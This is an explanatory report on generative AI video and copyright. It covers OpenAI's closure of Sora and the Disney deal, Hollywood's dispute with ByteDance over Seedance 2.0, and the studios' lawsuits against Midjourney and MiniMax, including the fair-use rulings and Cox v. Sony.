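Bloomberg's sources said the warrants were meant to align the two companies' interests if Sora succeeded. But the value of OpenAI's shares depends mostly on ChatGPT and its other products, so Disney could have made money from the warrants even if nobody had watched its characters on Sora. The arrangement was unusual for Disney, which normally charges cash and pursues even small infringers. Its past targets include sellers of crocheted Yodas on Etsy, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI won't pay a dime in cash*.

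The companies never completed the agreement for Disney to buy a stake. In December, it still depended on final contracts and on approval by both companies, though some coverage reported that Disney had already bought the stake.

### The closure

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April. The API, which let other companies' software use the model, was to stay open until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Disney's executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Stealth Optional's *Open AI's Sora Was Losing $1M per Day*.

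By then Sora had lost much of its audience. The research firm Sensor Tower told The Verge (2026) that it estimated 4.8 million downloads in October, 6.1 million in November, 3.2 million in December and 2.1 million in January. Its figures imply a 48 percent fall in December, while another firm, Appfigures, put the fall at 32 percent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Both estimates show downloads falling sharply at a time of year when most apps do well.

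Download counts don't show how many users stayed. The Wall Street Journal found that Sora grew to about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000, while costing about $1 million a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. At half a million users, that is roughly $2 per user per day. Outlook Respawn, a little-known website, puts total in-app purchases over the app's whole life at $2.1 million, which would have paid for about two days. Even ten times that revenue would have covered only three weeks.

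The underlying problem, which Altman had described in the October post, was that people were generating far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them "for very small audiences". OpenAI had to pay for the computation behind every clip, including those that only the user's friends saw. A network such as TikTok does not pay to film its users' videos, and it can spread the cost of storing a popular one over millions of views.

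A million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, is still not much for OpenAI, which had announced a new investment of $110 billion in February, according to TheWrap. OpenAI lacked processors more than money. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that "we just are facing a lack of compute" and that closing Sora was a matter of priorities, as quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. An internal memo gave the same reason for not moving Sora into ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the processors for coding and business products, where Anthropic was gaining ground, and it moved Sora's researchers to long-term work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

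### Did legal pressure close Sora?

Because of legal trouble, OpenAI had to build controls for copyright owners, negotiate with agencies and the union, and block clips that users wanted to make. The Decoder lists copyright among several likely reasons for the closure, and the Wall Street Journal's investigation mentions copyright alongside worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage the company's reputation.

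This pressure was probably not the main reason OpenAI closed Sora, because it was greatest in October, when OpenAI changed its rules and kept the app open. By March, OpenAI had an agreement in principle with Disney, the kind of copyright owner most able to sue, and a joint statement with the actors' union. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that OpenAI was also weeks away from being able to license Sora's tools to Hollywood studios.

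A shortage of processors also explains the shutdown dates better than a fear of lawsuits does. OpenAI planned to keep the API open for five months after the app closed, even though its users could still have generated infringing clips. It also kept offering image generation in ChatGPT, which raises many of the same copyright questions but needs much less computation.

The copyright restrictions might have led indirectly to Sora's closure by driving users away, since characters were clearly part of the attraction. But downloads rose in November, the month after Altman promised the new controls, and fell only in December. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI was planning to expand to more countries, and new users there could have hidden losses elsewhere. Competition is a simpler explanation for at least some of the decline. Google's video models were improving, and Chinese developers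 offered better ones at lower prices.

### The plan to revive Sora

Articles in November 2026 suggested that OpenAI might bring Sora back. One of them, a column on DoNews, described a plan that The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* had reported in October. Under that plan, which OpenAI was negotiating, a startup would take over Sora, adapt it for film-makers and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would not reopen the app itself. OpenAI would receive shares in the startup in exchange, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

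The startup's founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks Animation; Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI; and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had earlier reported that they planned to train their own video models. When the talks became public, neither side had commented, and the two sides had not decided whether the startup would receive Sora's weights.

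With the weights, the startup could run Sora on its own machines, and studios that objected to the output would probably sue the startup first. OpenAI could still face claims over training because it made the original copies. The startup could face a similar claim if a court treated the weights themselves as a copy.

A professional version would need to be more dependable than the app was. DoNews describes Sora's results as random and hard to reproduce, which made it a poor fit for film budgets and delivery schedules. Someone making a joke for friends can accept a strange result, but a visual-effects company has to deliver the shot its client ordered.

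Disney remained interested in AI video. On the day of the closure, it said it respected OpenAI's decision and would "continue to engage with AI platforms", without naming any. By the end of March it was looking at other AI companies, according to the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The major studios took a much harder line with ByteDance, sending it letters of complaint about Seedance 2.0.

### Who lost what

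No money changed hands between Disney and OpenAI, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. OpenAI gave up an expected $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the investment it had announced in February. It also lost its first major licence for characters and the business Disney had promised it. It could not recover the money it had already spent on running Sora either way.

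Disney kept its $1 billion and its characters, but it missed a paper profit on OpenAI shares. The February investment valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, 46 percent more than the $500 billion in Disney's agreement. If the number of shares had not changed in between, Disney's stake would have been worth about $1.46 billion, a gain of about $460 million. Any new shares would have reduced that gain, and the warrants would have added to it. Disney also had to drop its plans for Sora clips on Disney+.

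Software companies with products built on Sora's API had six months from the announcement to find another model. Users of the app had to export their videos before OpenAI deleted them, and could spend any remaining credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The copyright owners and performers who objected in October had spent time and legal fees on a service that lasted seven months. They were unlikely to recover those costs from the revenue share that Altman proposed. If users spent only $2.1 million in the app, half of that would have been about $1 million, to be divided among every studio, publisher and games company whose characters appeared.

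## Seedance 2.0 and the studios' letters to ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. Within eight days, five Hollywood studios and their trade body, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), had sent the company cease-and-desist letters, which demand that the recipient stop but have no legal force of their own. ByteDance postponed the model's release abroad, added filters and watermarks in response to the dispute, and brought the model to the United States on 7 April. In August it signed an agreement on safeguards with the MPA. The dispute never established what ByteDance had copied to build the model.

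### The first clips and the letters

The best-known clip appeared on 11 February, a day before the official launch. Ruairi Robinson posted a video on X of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fistfight, and wrote that he had made it with a two-line prompt. The screenwriter Rhett Reese responded, "It's likely over for us," according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

ByteDance first offered the model in its editing app Jianying to people with an account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Most of the early clips came from users in China, but they spread quickly on X. They included a duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool, a battle between Thanos and Superman, and new endings for *Game of Thrones*.

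The MPA's chief executive, Charles Rivkin, called on ByteDance to stop on the day of the launch. Disney's lawyers sent it a letter on 13 February. Paramount had sent one by 16 February, and Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony had by the end of that week. On 20 February the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. It gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing what steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

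The Cruise and Pitt clip, to which news reports often trace the letters, gave the studios little to sue over. The actors have the obvious claim, under the right of publicity, because the clip shows their faces. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, protested about the use of its members' voices and likenesses. The studios concentrated on characters, and Disney's examples included Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the clips were perhaps too short to infringe a storyline, but that characters such as Spider-Man are based on underlying artistic works. She was more concerned about harm to real people than about Disney's losses.

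### What the studios accused ByteDance of

Disney alleged that ByteDance had trained Seedance on Disney's works without paying and had supplied it with "a pirated library" of Disney characters, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. Warner Bros. called the use of its material in training "a deliberate design choice", Davies reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. ByteDance did not respond to questions from Information Age about whether it had trained on copyrighted material, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists its training data as undisclosed.

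As with Sora, the clips alone cannot settle that question, because the model could have learned the characters from trailers or fan videos. Users can also give Seedance their own pictures and footage. One creator compared a shot from the racing film *F1* with a near-exact copy made in Seedance, supposedly for nine cents. If the creator uploaded the original shot as a reference, the copy is weak evidence of what the model was trained on.

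The claim about output is easier to support, because anyone can compare a clip with a film. It is harder to decide who made the copy. On 16 February, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". The MPA rejected that description, arguing that ByteDance had copied and distributed the studios' works "by its own conduct", which would make the company a direct infringer. That argument became more important a month later, after the decision in *Cox v. Sony*.

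The third complaint was that ByteDance had launched without safeguards. US copyright law does not require a filter, so lacking one is not itself infringement, but it can help to prove other parts of a case. Disney called the copying "willful", which would raise the maximum statutory damages if a court agreed. The MPA called infringement a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance, which is close to what a copyright owner now has to prove under *Cox* to hold a service responsible for its users' infringement.

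Warner Bros. also alleged that AI companies follow a pattern of infringing copyright to market a product, then adding safeguards when legal pressure builds, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). The timing is consistent with this, since Seedance had weeks of free publicity before the filters arrived, but it does not prove that ByteDance planned it.

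### The delayed release abroad

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, to businesses through its cloud division, BytePlus, and to consumers outside China through a separate app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. On 14 March, The Information's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model* reported that the company had suspended the launch because of the copyright disputes, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify this or reach ByteDance for comment. But Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) published its own report three days later, so the pause is fairly well established.

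Also on 17 March, the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They demanded that the company shut Seedance down immediately and remove unlicensed works from its data, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026). They dismissed its promised safeguards as "a delay tactic". Both senators sat on the Judiciary Committee, but their letter could not compel ByteDance to act. About a week later, the company was expanding Seedance to new countries.

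| Date in 2026 | Where ByteDance offered Seedance 2.0 to consumers |
|---|---|
| 12 February | China, through Jianying |
| By 25 March | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, for some paying users of CapCut |
| 25 March | More markets in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | Europe, and further markets in the same three regions |
| 31 March | Japan |
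| 7 April | United States |

These dates come from *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) by CapCut, the international version of Jianying. According to the film-making site No Film School, the US release was gradual, and the company warned that the model might take some time to reach everyone.

The first foreign users got access about ten days later than the mid-March plan, and Americans about three weeks later. Japan, which had opened an investigation into copies of anime characters, and the United States were among the last countries to get the model. CapCut did not explain the order, but legal caution is the most likely reason. BytePlus was similarly careful. It opened the model to business customers in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

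The foreign release began around the time OpenAI announced it would close Sora. Disney therefore lost the service to which it had agreed to license its characters just as an unlicensed competitor was expanding.

### What the filters and watermarks do

CapCut blocks prompts and uploads that break its rules, then reviews each generated clip before the user sees it. It also stopped users from making videos out of pictures or footage containing real faces. Before release, it had an outside firm try to get past the safeguards.

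If the Cruise and Pitt clip came from two lines of text, as Robinson wrote, the ban on uploading faces would not have stopped it. Only a check on the prompt or the finished video can catch clips like this one and Sora's clips of Bryan Cranston, and that check has to detect a famous face or character even when the user never typed the name.

Business customers had more freedom. BytePlus also blocked realistic faces as source material, but it gave approved customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people and let them use real people's faces with explicit permission. An approved advertising agency with a signed release from an actor could therefore use the actor's face, which an ordinary CapCut user with the same release could not do.

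The rules in China are less clear. SuperCLUE's testers ran into Seedance 2.5's restrictions on real people in October, yet in Guangzhui's November test the same model generated the dance by Jensen Huang and Lisa Su. The testers may have used different products or uploaded different material, but the restrictions evidently did not block every video of real people. Restrictions could also differ for people who used Seedance through other companies. The reseller Higgsfield, for example, sold Seedance 2.0 at 30 cents a second, and its customers were subject to whatever checks Higgsfield and ByteDance applied there.

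CapCut adds a visible label to its clips, attaches C2PA Content Credentials (a standard record of how a file was made), and embeds an invisible watermark. Someone can crop out the label, and a copy made by filming the screen won't include the attached record. ByteDance designed the watermark to identify a clip even after people have altered it or shared it elsewhere, according to The Next Web (2026).

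A watermark can establish where a clip came from, though it does not prevent infringement. The MPA's letter relied on videos "publicly attributed to Seedance", which usually means the person who posted the video named the model. A reliable watermark would be better evidence, but ByteDance controls the watermarking technology, so a studio would probably need its cooperation or a court order to use it.

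### The agreement of August 2026

On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream, on services including CapCut, the AI generation site Dreamina, TikTok and TikTok's separate US joint venture. In their joint announcement, reproduced in *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (Piracy Monitor, 2026), they said Seedance 2.5 had better protection than its predecessor. *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the memorandum was the MPA's first agreement with ByteDance.

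Neither side published the details of the agreement, as TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted, so outsiders cannot tell which characters the filters cover, how often they may fail, or what happens if ByteDance relaxes them. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* says that the agreement is not a licence and that the studios are "not obviously being paid" for anything ByteDance may have used in training. The agreement covers output and does not resolve the first complaint in the studios' letters.

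### Why the studios have not sued ByteDance

No major studio is known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance. Some of the studios that sent it letters have sued MiniMax, another Chinese company, so being based in China does not rule out a lawsuit in the United States, though it makes some claims much harder than others.

The claim over training is the hardest for the studios to pursue. US copyright law generally applies only to infringement in the United States. If ByteDance copied films onto servers in China, a studio might have no claim under US law, even if it could prove that every copy existed. The studio could sue in China under Chinese law, but it would then face ByteDance in the company's home courts.

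A studio suing ByteDance would also need evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to open its records, which a letter cannot. In the studios' case against Midjourney, a US magistrate judge approved a protocol on 29 September that requires Midjourney to copy its image and video training data into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors (2026). China's Data Security Law would complicate a similar order against ByteDance, because it forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

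Claims over output are more practical. A studio can collect much of the evidence for them by using the service, and ByteDance became easier to sue in April, when it released Seedance to Americans and began supplying clips inside the United States. The studios had already focused on output in their cases against Midjourney and MiniMax, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains.

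Even a win in court would not give the studios everything they want. A US judge could award damages and order ByteDance to stop offering Seedance to Americans, and ByteDance has so many American customers that ignoring the ruling would be expensive. But Chinese courts rarely enforce US judgments, so an order to delete a dataset or retrain a model in China might have no effect.

Negotiation was also faster than suing. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and more than fifteen months later the two sides were still arranging the handover of training data. ByteDance had filters in place about six weeks after the first letter. It also had a reason to cooperate, because it wanted Hollywood's business. In the spring it demonstrated Seedance in Santa Monica and advertised 100 US jobs, and it later began talks about funding AI-generated films, according to Los Angeles Times reporting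 cited in The Decoder's *Hollywood wants Seedance banned and reportedly also wants to keep using it*.

### Did the pressure work?

The letters had at least some effect on Seedance 2.0's output. In *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, the Motion Picture Association credits ByteDance with taking its feedback and adding new safeguards, and says it is still monitoring for infringement. Disney had seen similar results from letters to other companies. Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters after a letter in September 2025, and Google reportedly removed dozens of videos after another in December.

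An outside test is more useful than statements from the MPA and ByteDance, because both benefit from saying that the safeguards improved. In October, the startup VN.ai published an audit of 15 image and video models, which Deadline reported and Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* summarised in Russian. Seedance 2.5 had improved noticeably since the studios' letters, though the summary gives no rate for it. All 15 models, including Seedance, produced a protected character at least once when the prompt did not name it.

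That last result may be less serious than it sounds, because almost any filter would fail such a test. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts and a tester makes 300, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The failure rate therefore matters far more than whether a model ever failed. Even a 1 percent rate can be a serious problem for a popular service, because a million attempts would produce 10,000 infringing clips.

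The audit's published rates measure something narrower, which VN.ai calls brand safety. A model fails if it puts a known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney v8.1 failed on 37 percent of text prompts, and MiniMax's H3 failed in 55 percent of cases when it made video from a supplied picture. These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that H3 is worse than Midjourney. They also depend on the prompts VN.ai chose and don't estimate how often ordinary users make such clips.

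VN.ai sells checks of this kind, so alarming results bring it customers. That is a reason to want to see its methods and full figures, but it does not explain why Seedance in particular would do better than before. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is unknown.

The studios' and senators' other demands went largely unmet. ByteDance has not publicly identified its training data, announced any payment to the studios, or withdrawn the model. It replaced Seedance 2.0 with a more capable model, which it also offered on the US version of TikTok.

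### The cost to lawful users

CapCut's filter cannot distinguish a director who has an actor's written consent to a digital replica from a fan with a magazine photograph. The studios' success therefore also restricts some people who have infringed nothing.

SuperCLUE's October test gave blocked tasks a score of zero, so it offers a rough idea of how much refusals can lower a model's score. The rule also affected Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6, according to 快科技. Seedance scored 64.63, two points behind Wan 3.0's 66.63. If all tasks counted equally, zeros on 3 percent of them would explain the gap, because 66.63 × 0.97 is about 64.6. With zeros on just under 10 percent, Seedance's average on the remaining tasks would have matched that of H3, the winner. SuperCLUE's summary does not give the number of zeros, and some came from limits on clip length, so these figures only show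 how few refusals it takes to change a ranking.

When a service refuses a shot, the production has to rewrite the prompt, apply for business access, or move to a model with weaker checks, such as H3, whose weights it can download. If it switches models, the studios' pressure on ByteDance will have moved the work to a model with fewer protections for the studios' characters.

Hollywood has not stopped using Seedance either. Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer on *The Simpsons*, told the Los Angeles Times that many studios have not officially approved the model but quietly tolerate it on a "don't ask, don't tell" basis. If somebody later claims that a finished shot copies their work, the studio may have no record of which model made the shot or what reference images went into it, and the artist may have no written approval for using Seedance.

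## The studios' lawsuits against Midjourney and MiniMax

On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company best known for its image generator, in federal court in Los Angeles. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately in September, and that month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company that later released H3. Judge John Kronstadt joined the two Midjourney cases in November, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

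By autumn 2026, no judge had decided whether Midjourney or MiniMax had infringed the studios' copyrights, but the lawsuits had progressed further than the letters to ByteDance.

### What the studios claim against Midjourney

Disney and Universal allege in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) that Midjourney built its image generator with "innumerable unauthorized copies" of their work. Midjourney was about to release a video model. The studios had seen no clips from it, but they argue that Midjourney had begun training it and was therefore "very likely already infringing".

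The studios also claim that the pictures themselves infringe. A subscriber who asks for Darth Vader in a particular setting gets a detailed picture to download, and the studios call the service a "virtual vending machine" for their characters. The prompt need not name the character, according to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a summary of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler. If the court decides that Midjourney's users made these copies, the studios want it to hold Midjourney secondarily liable.

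The studios say the infringement was wilful because they had asked Midjourney to stop and it kept releasing new versions. They proposed that Midjourney refuse prompts that ask for their characters and screen finished pictures. Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity, so it could evidently control some of what its model showed. Recognising thousands of characters is harder than recognising nudity, and the VN.ai audit found no model that blocked them all, but a filter could still catch most of them.

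### Fair use and the studios' own AI tools

Midjourney's main defence is fair use. The company argued in its answer that the law must allow limited use of copyrighted material so that people can create new technologies, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps as Midjourney responds* (2025).

Midjourney also argues that the studios do what they accuse it of doing, and it asked for records of their AI use. In June 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ordered the studios to produce some of this information. He rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or as covered by the protection for lawyers' work on a case, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

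Midjourney asked for a review of that order on 29 June. It argued that if the studios train models on other people's works, that is "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use" (quoted in Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). It also accused the studios of "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse to help a party that has behaved wrongly in the same matter. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, had called Midjourney's actions a "fishing expedition". The two sides finished their written arguments in July, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

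How much this argument helps Midjourney depends on how the studios have used AI themselves. If a studio scraped other people's pictures to train its own model, its lawyers will struggle to call the practice theft. If a studio paid for a model trained on licensed material, that would help the studios by suggesting that Midjourney could have paid for licensed material too. If a Disney artist used Midjourney for concept art, that would show only that the product is useful. Even a common industry practice can be unlawful, so the records could weaken the studios' case but probably could not defeat it.

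### The order on training data

In November 2025, Midjourney chose to answer the studios' questions about its training by producing the data instead of describing it. The two sides took ten more months to agree on how Midjourney would produce it. Their agreement, which Richlin approved on 29 September 2026, covers the video model and versions 4 to 8 of the image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

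Midjourney has to identify everywhere it stores the datasets and copy them in full, including captions, file information and any embeddings it kept. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a picture contains, and similar pictures have similar lists. A named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios' lawyers can question that person under oath. The two sides share the costs.

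The studios can search this data for their own films, which they could not do with ByteDance. Embeddings would help them find altered or cropped frames. A caption that reads "Darth Vader" would make it hard for Midjourney to argue that the model learned the character by accident. The file information might also show whether a film came from a purchased disc, a public trailer or a pirate site, which has mattered a great deal in other AI cases.

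Public accounts of the case give no trial date. The parties proposed schedules about three months apart, and Kronstadt set 19 August 2026 as the deadline for private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. The case was still going six weeks after that deadline. These cases can take years. Midjourney is also a defendant in a suit that artists filed in January 2023, and the judge in that case has moved the hearing on the main legal questions to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

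### What judges have decided about training

Three US rulings matter most, and none of them concerns a video model.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded some from pirate sites and had bought others in print and scanned them. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that both the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, according to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025). However, he held that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", as quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

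Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no meaningful evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the court "had no choice" on that evidence and that "the consequences of this ruling are limited", as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense*. Later plaintiffs could still win by showing that large volumes of AI output will reduce demand for their work. The case has continued over how Meta obtained the books. In summer 2026, Chhabria refused to let the authors appeal early on whether downloading pirated copies is infringement regardless of how they are later used, though he called the question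 difficult, according to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*.

However, the first US appeal court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to develop an AI legal search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with its owner, Thomson Reuters.

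Rights owners welcomed the decision. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection carries some weight when the copied work is a one-sentence summary of a judge's reasoning, but it would not help a defendant who copied a character such as Darth Vader.

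None of these rulings binds Kronstadt. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges in another part of California, and the Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. More rulings may come before Kronstadt's. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has been asked to rule on fair use in the combined suits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, calls this the "latest and most important opportunity" to settle the matter.

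Judges have also let two suits over video proceed. In June 2026, a California judge allowed a claim that Meta downloaded films through the file-sharing system BitTorrent to train AI (Lee, 2026, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). In October, another California judge let YouTube creators continue a suit alleging that ByteDance scraped millions of videos to train its text-to-video products, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The creators say ByteDance also got around YouTube's technical protections. Neither judge has ruled on fair use.

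### The four factors applied to a video model

A developer can argue that training copies serve a different purpose from the films themselves. Nobody watches the copies, the model uses them to learn how cloth folds or how a face turns, and most users then make something unrelated to any particular film. The studios focus on the product and argue that a film and a generated clip are both entertainment. They can rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which made it harder to defend a commercial use that has the same purpose as the original. Much depends on which use the court treats as typical, because the same model can make a toothpaste advertisement and a Spider-Man fight.

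**Nature of the work.** Films and their characters are highly creative, which favours the studios. This factor seldom decides a case.

Fair use depends partly on how much of a work is copied, and AI developers usually copy whole works. Judges Alsup and Chhabria accepted that for books because the training needed complete text. If stock footage could have taught Midjourney's model how people walk, the company would have to explain why it needed *Star Wars*. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics are making a similar argument. According to Williams, Anthropic admitted that it did not need the lyrics, and the publishers say it therefore cannot claim to have taken only what was necessary.

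To show market harm, the studios can argue that a fan who makes a Minions picture on Midjourney has less reason to buy an official one. A ten-second clip is a poor substitute for a feature film, but it competes more directly with posters, short videos and licensed character services. Disney's planned agreement with OpenAI is evidence that companies will pay to use characters in AI video. It is weaker evidence of a market for training data, because the announcement did not mention training.

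Judges disagree about whether lost fees for training count as harm. Alsup and Chhabria thought the argument circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use was not fair use. Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation, replies that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should recognise the harm to them. As those markets grow, the fees become harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

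Midjourney's best argument is that a court should judge training separately from output. On this view, the copies made during training teach the model general facts about the visual world, and if some pictures infringe, a court can deal with those pictures without ruling the whole model unlawful. *Bartz* supports this argument. The argument is weaker here because the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, whereas the studios have filled their complaint with Midjourney's pictures of their characters.

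The studios' best argument is that training and output cannot be separated for this product, because Midjourney copied the characters and now sells pictures of them. Ross lost even though its search tool did not show users the headnotes, so by that reasoning Midjourney is in a worse position. Midjourney can answer that Ross wanted to replace Westlaw, while Midjourney's customers mostly want pictures that no studio sells.

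The studios have a better chance than the authors who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had, mainly because of the generated pictures of their characters. They could still lose their claim over training if they bring little evidence of lost sales or licences, as happened in *Kadrey*, but that would leave their claim over output intact.

### What *Cox* changes when users write the prompts

*Cox v. Sony* was about an internet provider that kept serving customers whom music companies had reported for piracy. The Supreme Court held in March 2026 that continuing to serve customers while knowing about their piracy was not enough for contributory liability. A copyright owner must now show that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

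That weakens one part of the studios' case. Before *Cox*, federal courts in California could hold an online service liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it. The studios wrote their complaint with that test in mind and used its phrase. Under *Cox*, ignoring the studios' letters does not by itself make Midjourney responsible for what its subscribers request. Midjourney also does not look like a service tailored to infringement, because people use it to make many lawful pictures.

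On 21 July, Midjourney asked Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim, arguing that it cannot be liable merely because some users exploit its service, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI had already successfully relied on the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision in its own litigation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026).

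The studios replied in August that Midjourney had ignored vicarious liability and that their complaints contained ample evidence of its intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They allege, for example, that Midjourney used their characters to promote its service. Midjourney answered that nothing they cite amounts to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

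Vicarious liability does not depend on intent, and at least one court has treated it as unaffected by *Cox*. In a music case against Meta, the judge said that contributory and vicarious infringement both remain, and that inducement is a way of proving contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026). The vicarious claim suits a hosted image or video service such as Midjourney well, because Midjourney runs every request on its own system, can refuse any of them, and collects a subscription fee. Its lawyers can argue that people subscribe for other reasons, so the fee is not a direct profit from infringement.

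The studios' direct infringement claim also survives *Cox*, which concerned only responsibility for someone else's copying. Part of that claim is about Midjourney's own actions. It made the training copies, and it chose any pictures of Minions that it displayed to attract customers. But for pictures that subscribers request, the court has to decide whether Midjourney or the subscriber did the copying.

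Midjourney's position resembles Sony's in the Supreme Court case about the Betamax video recorder. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explores this comparison. Universal and Disney sued Sony over television programmes that people recorded at home. The studios lost in 1984, partly because the machine had substantial lawful uses. By analogy, Midjourney supplies a tool, and the subscriber decides what to make with it.

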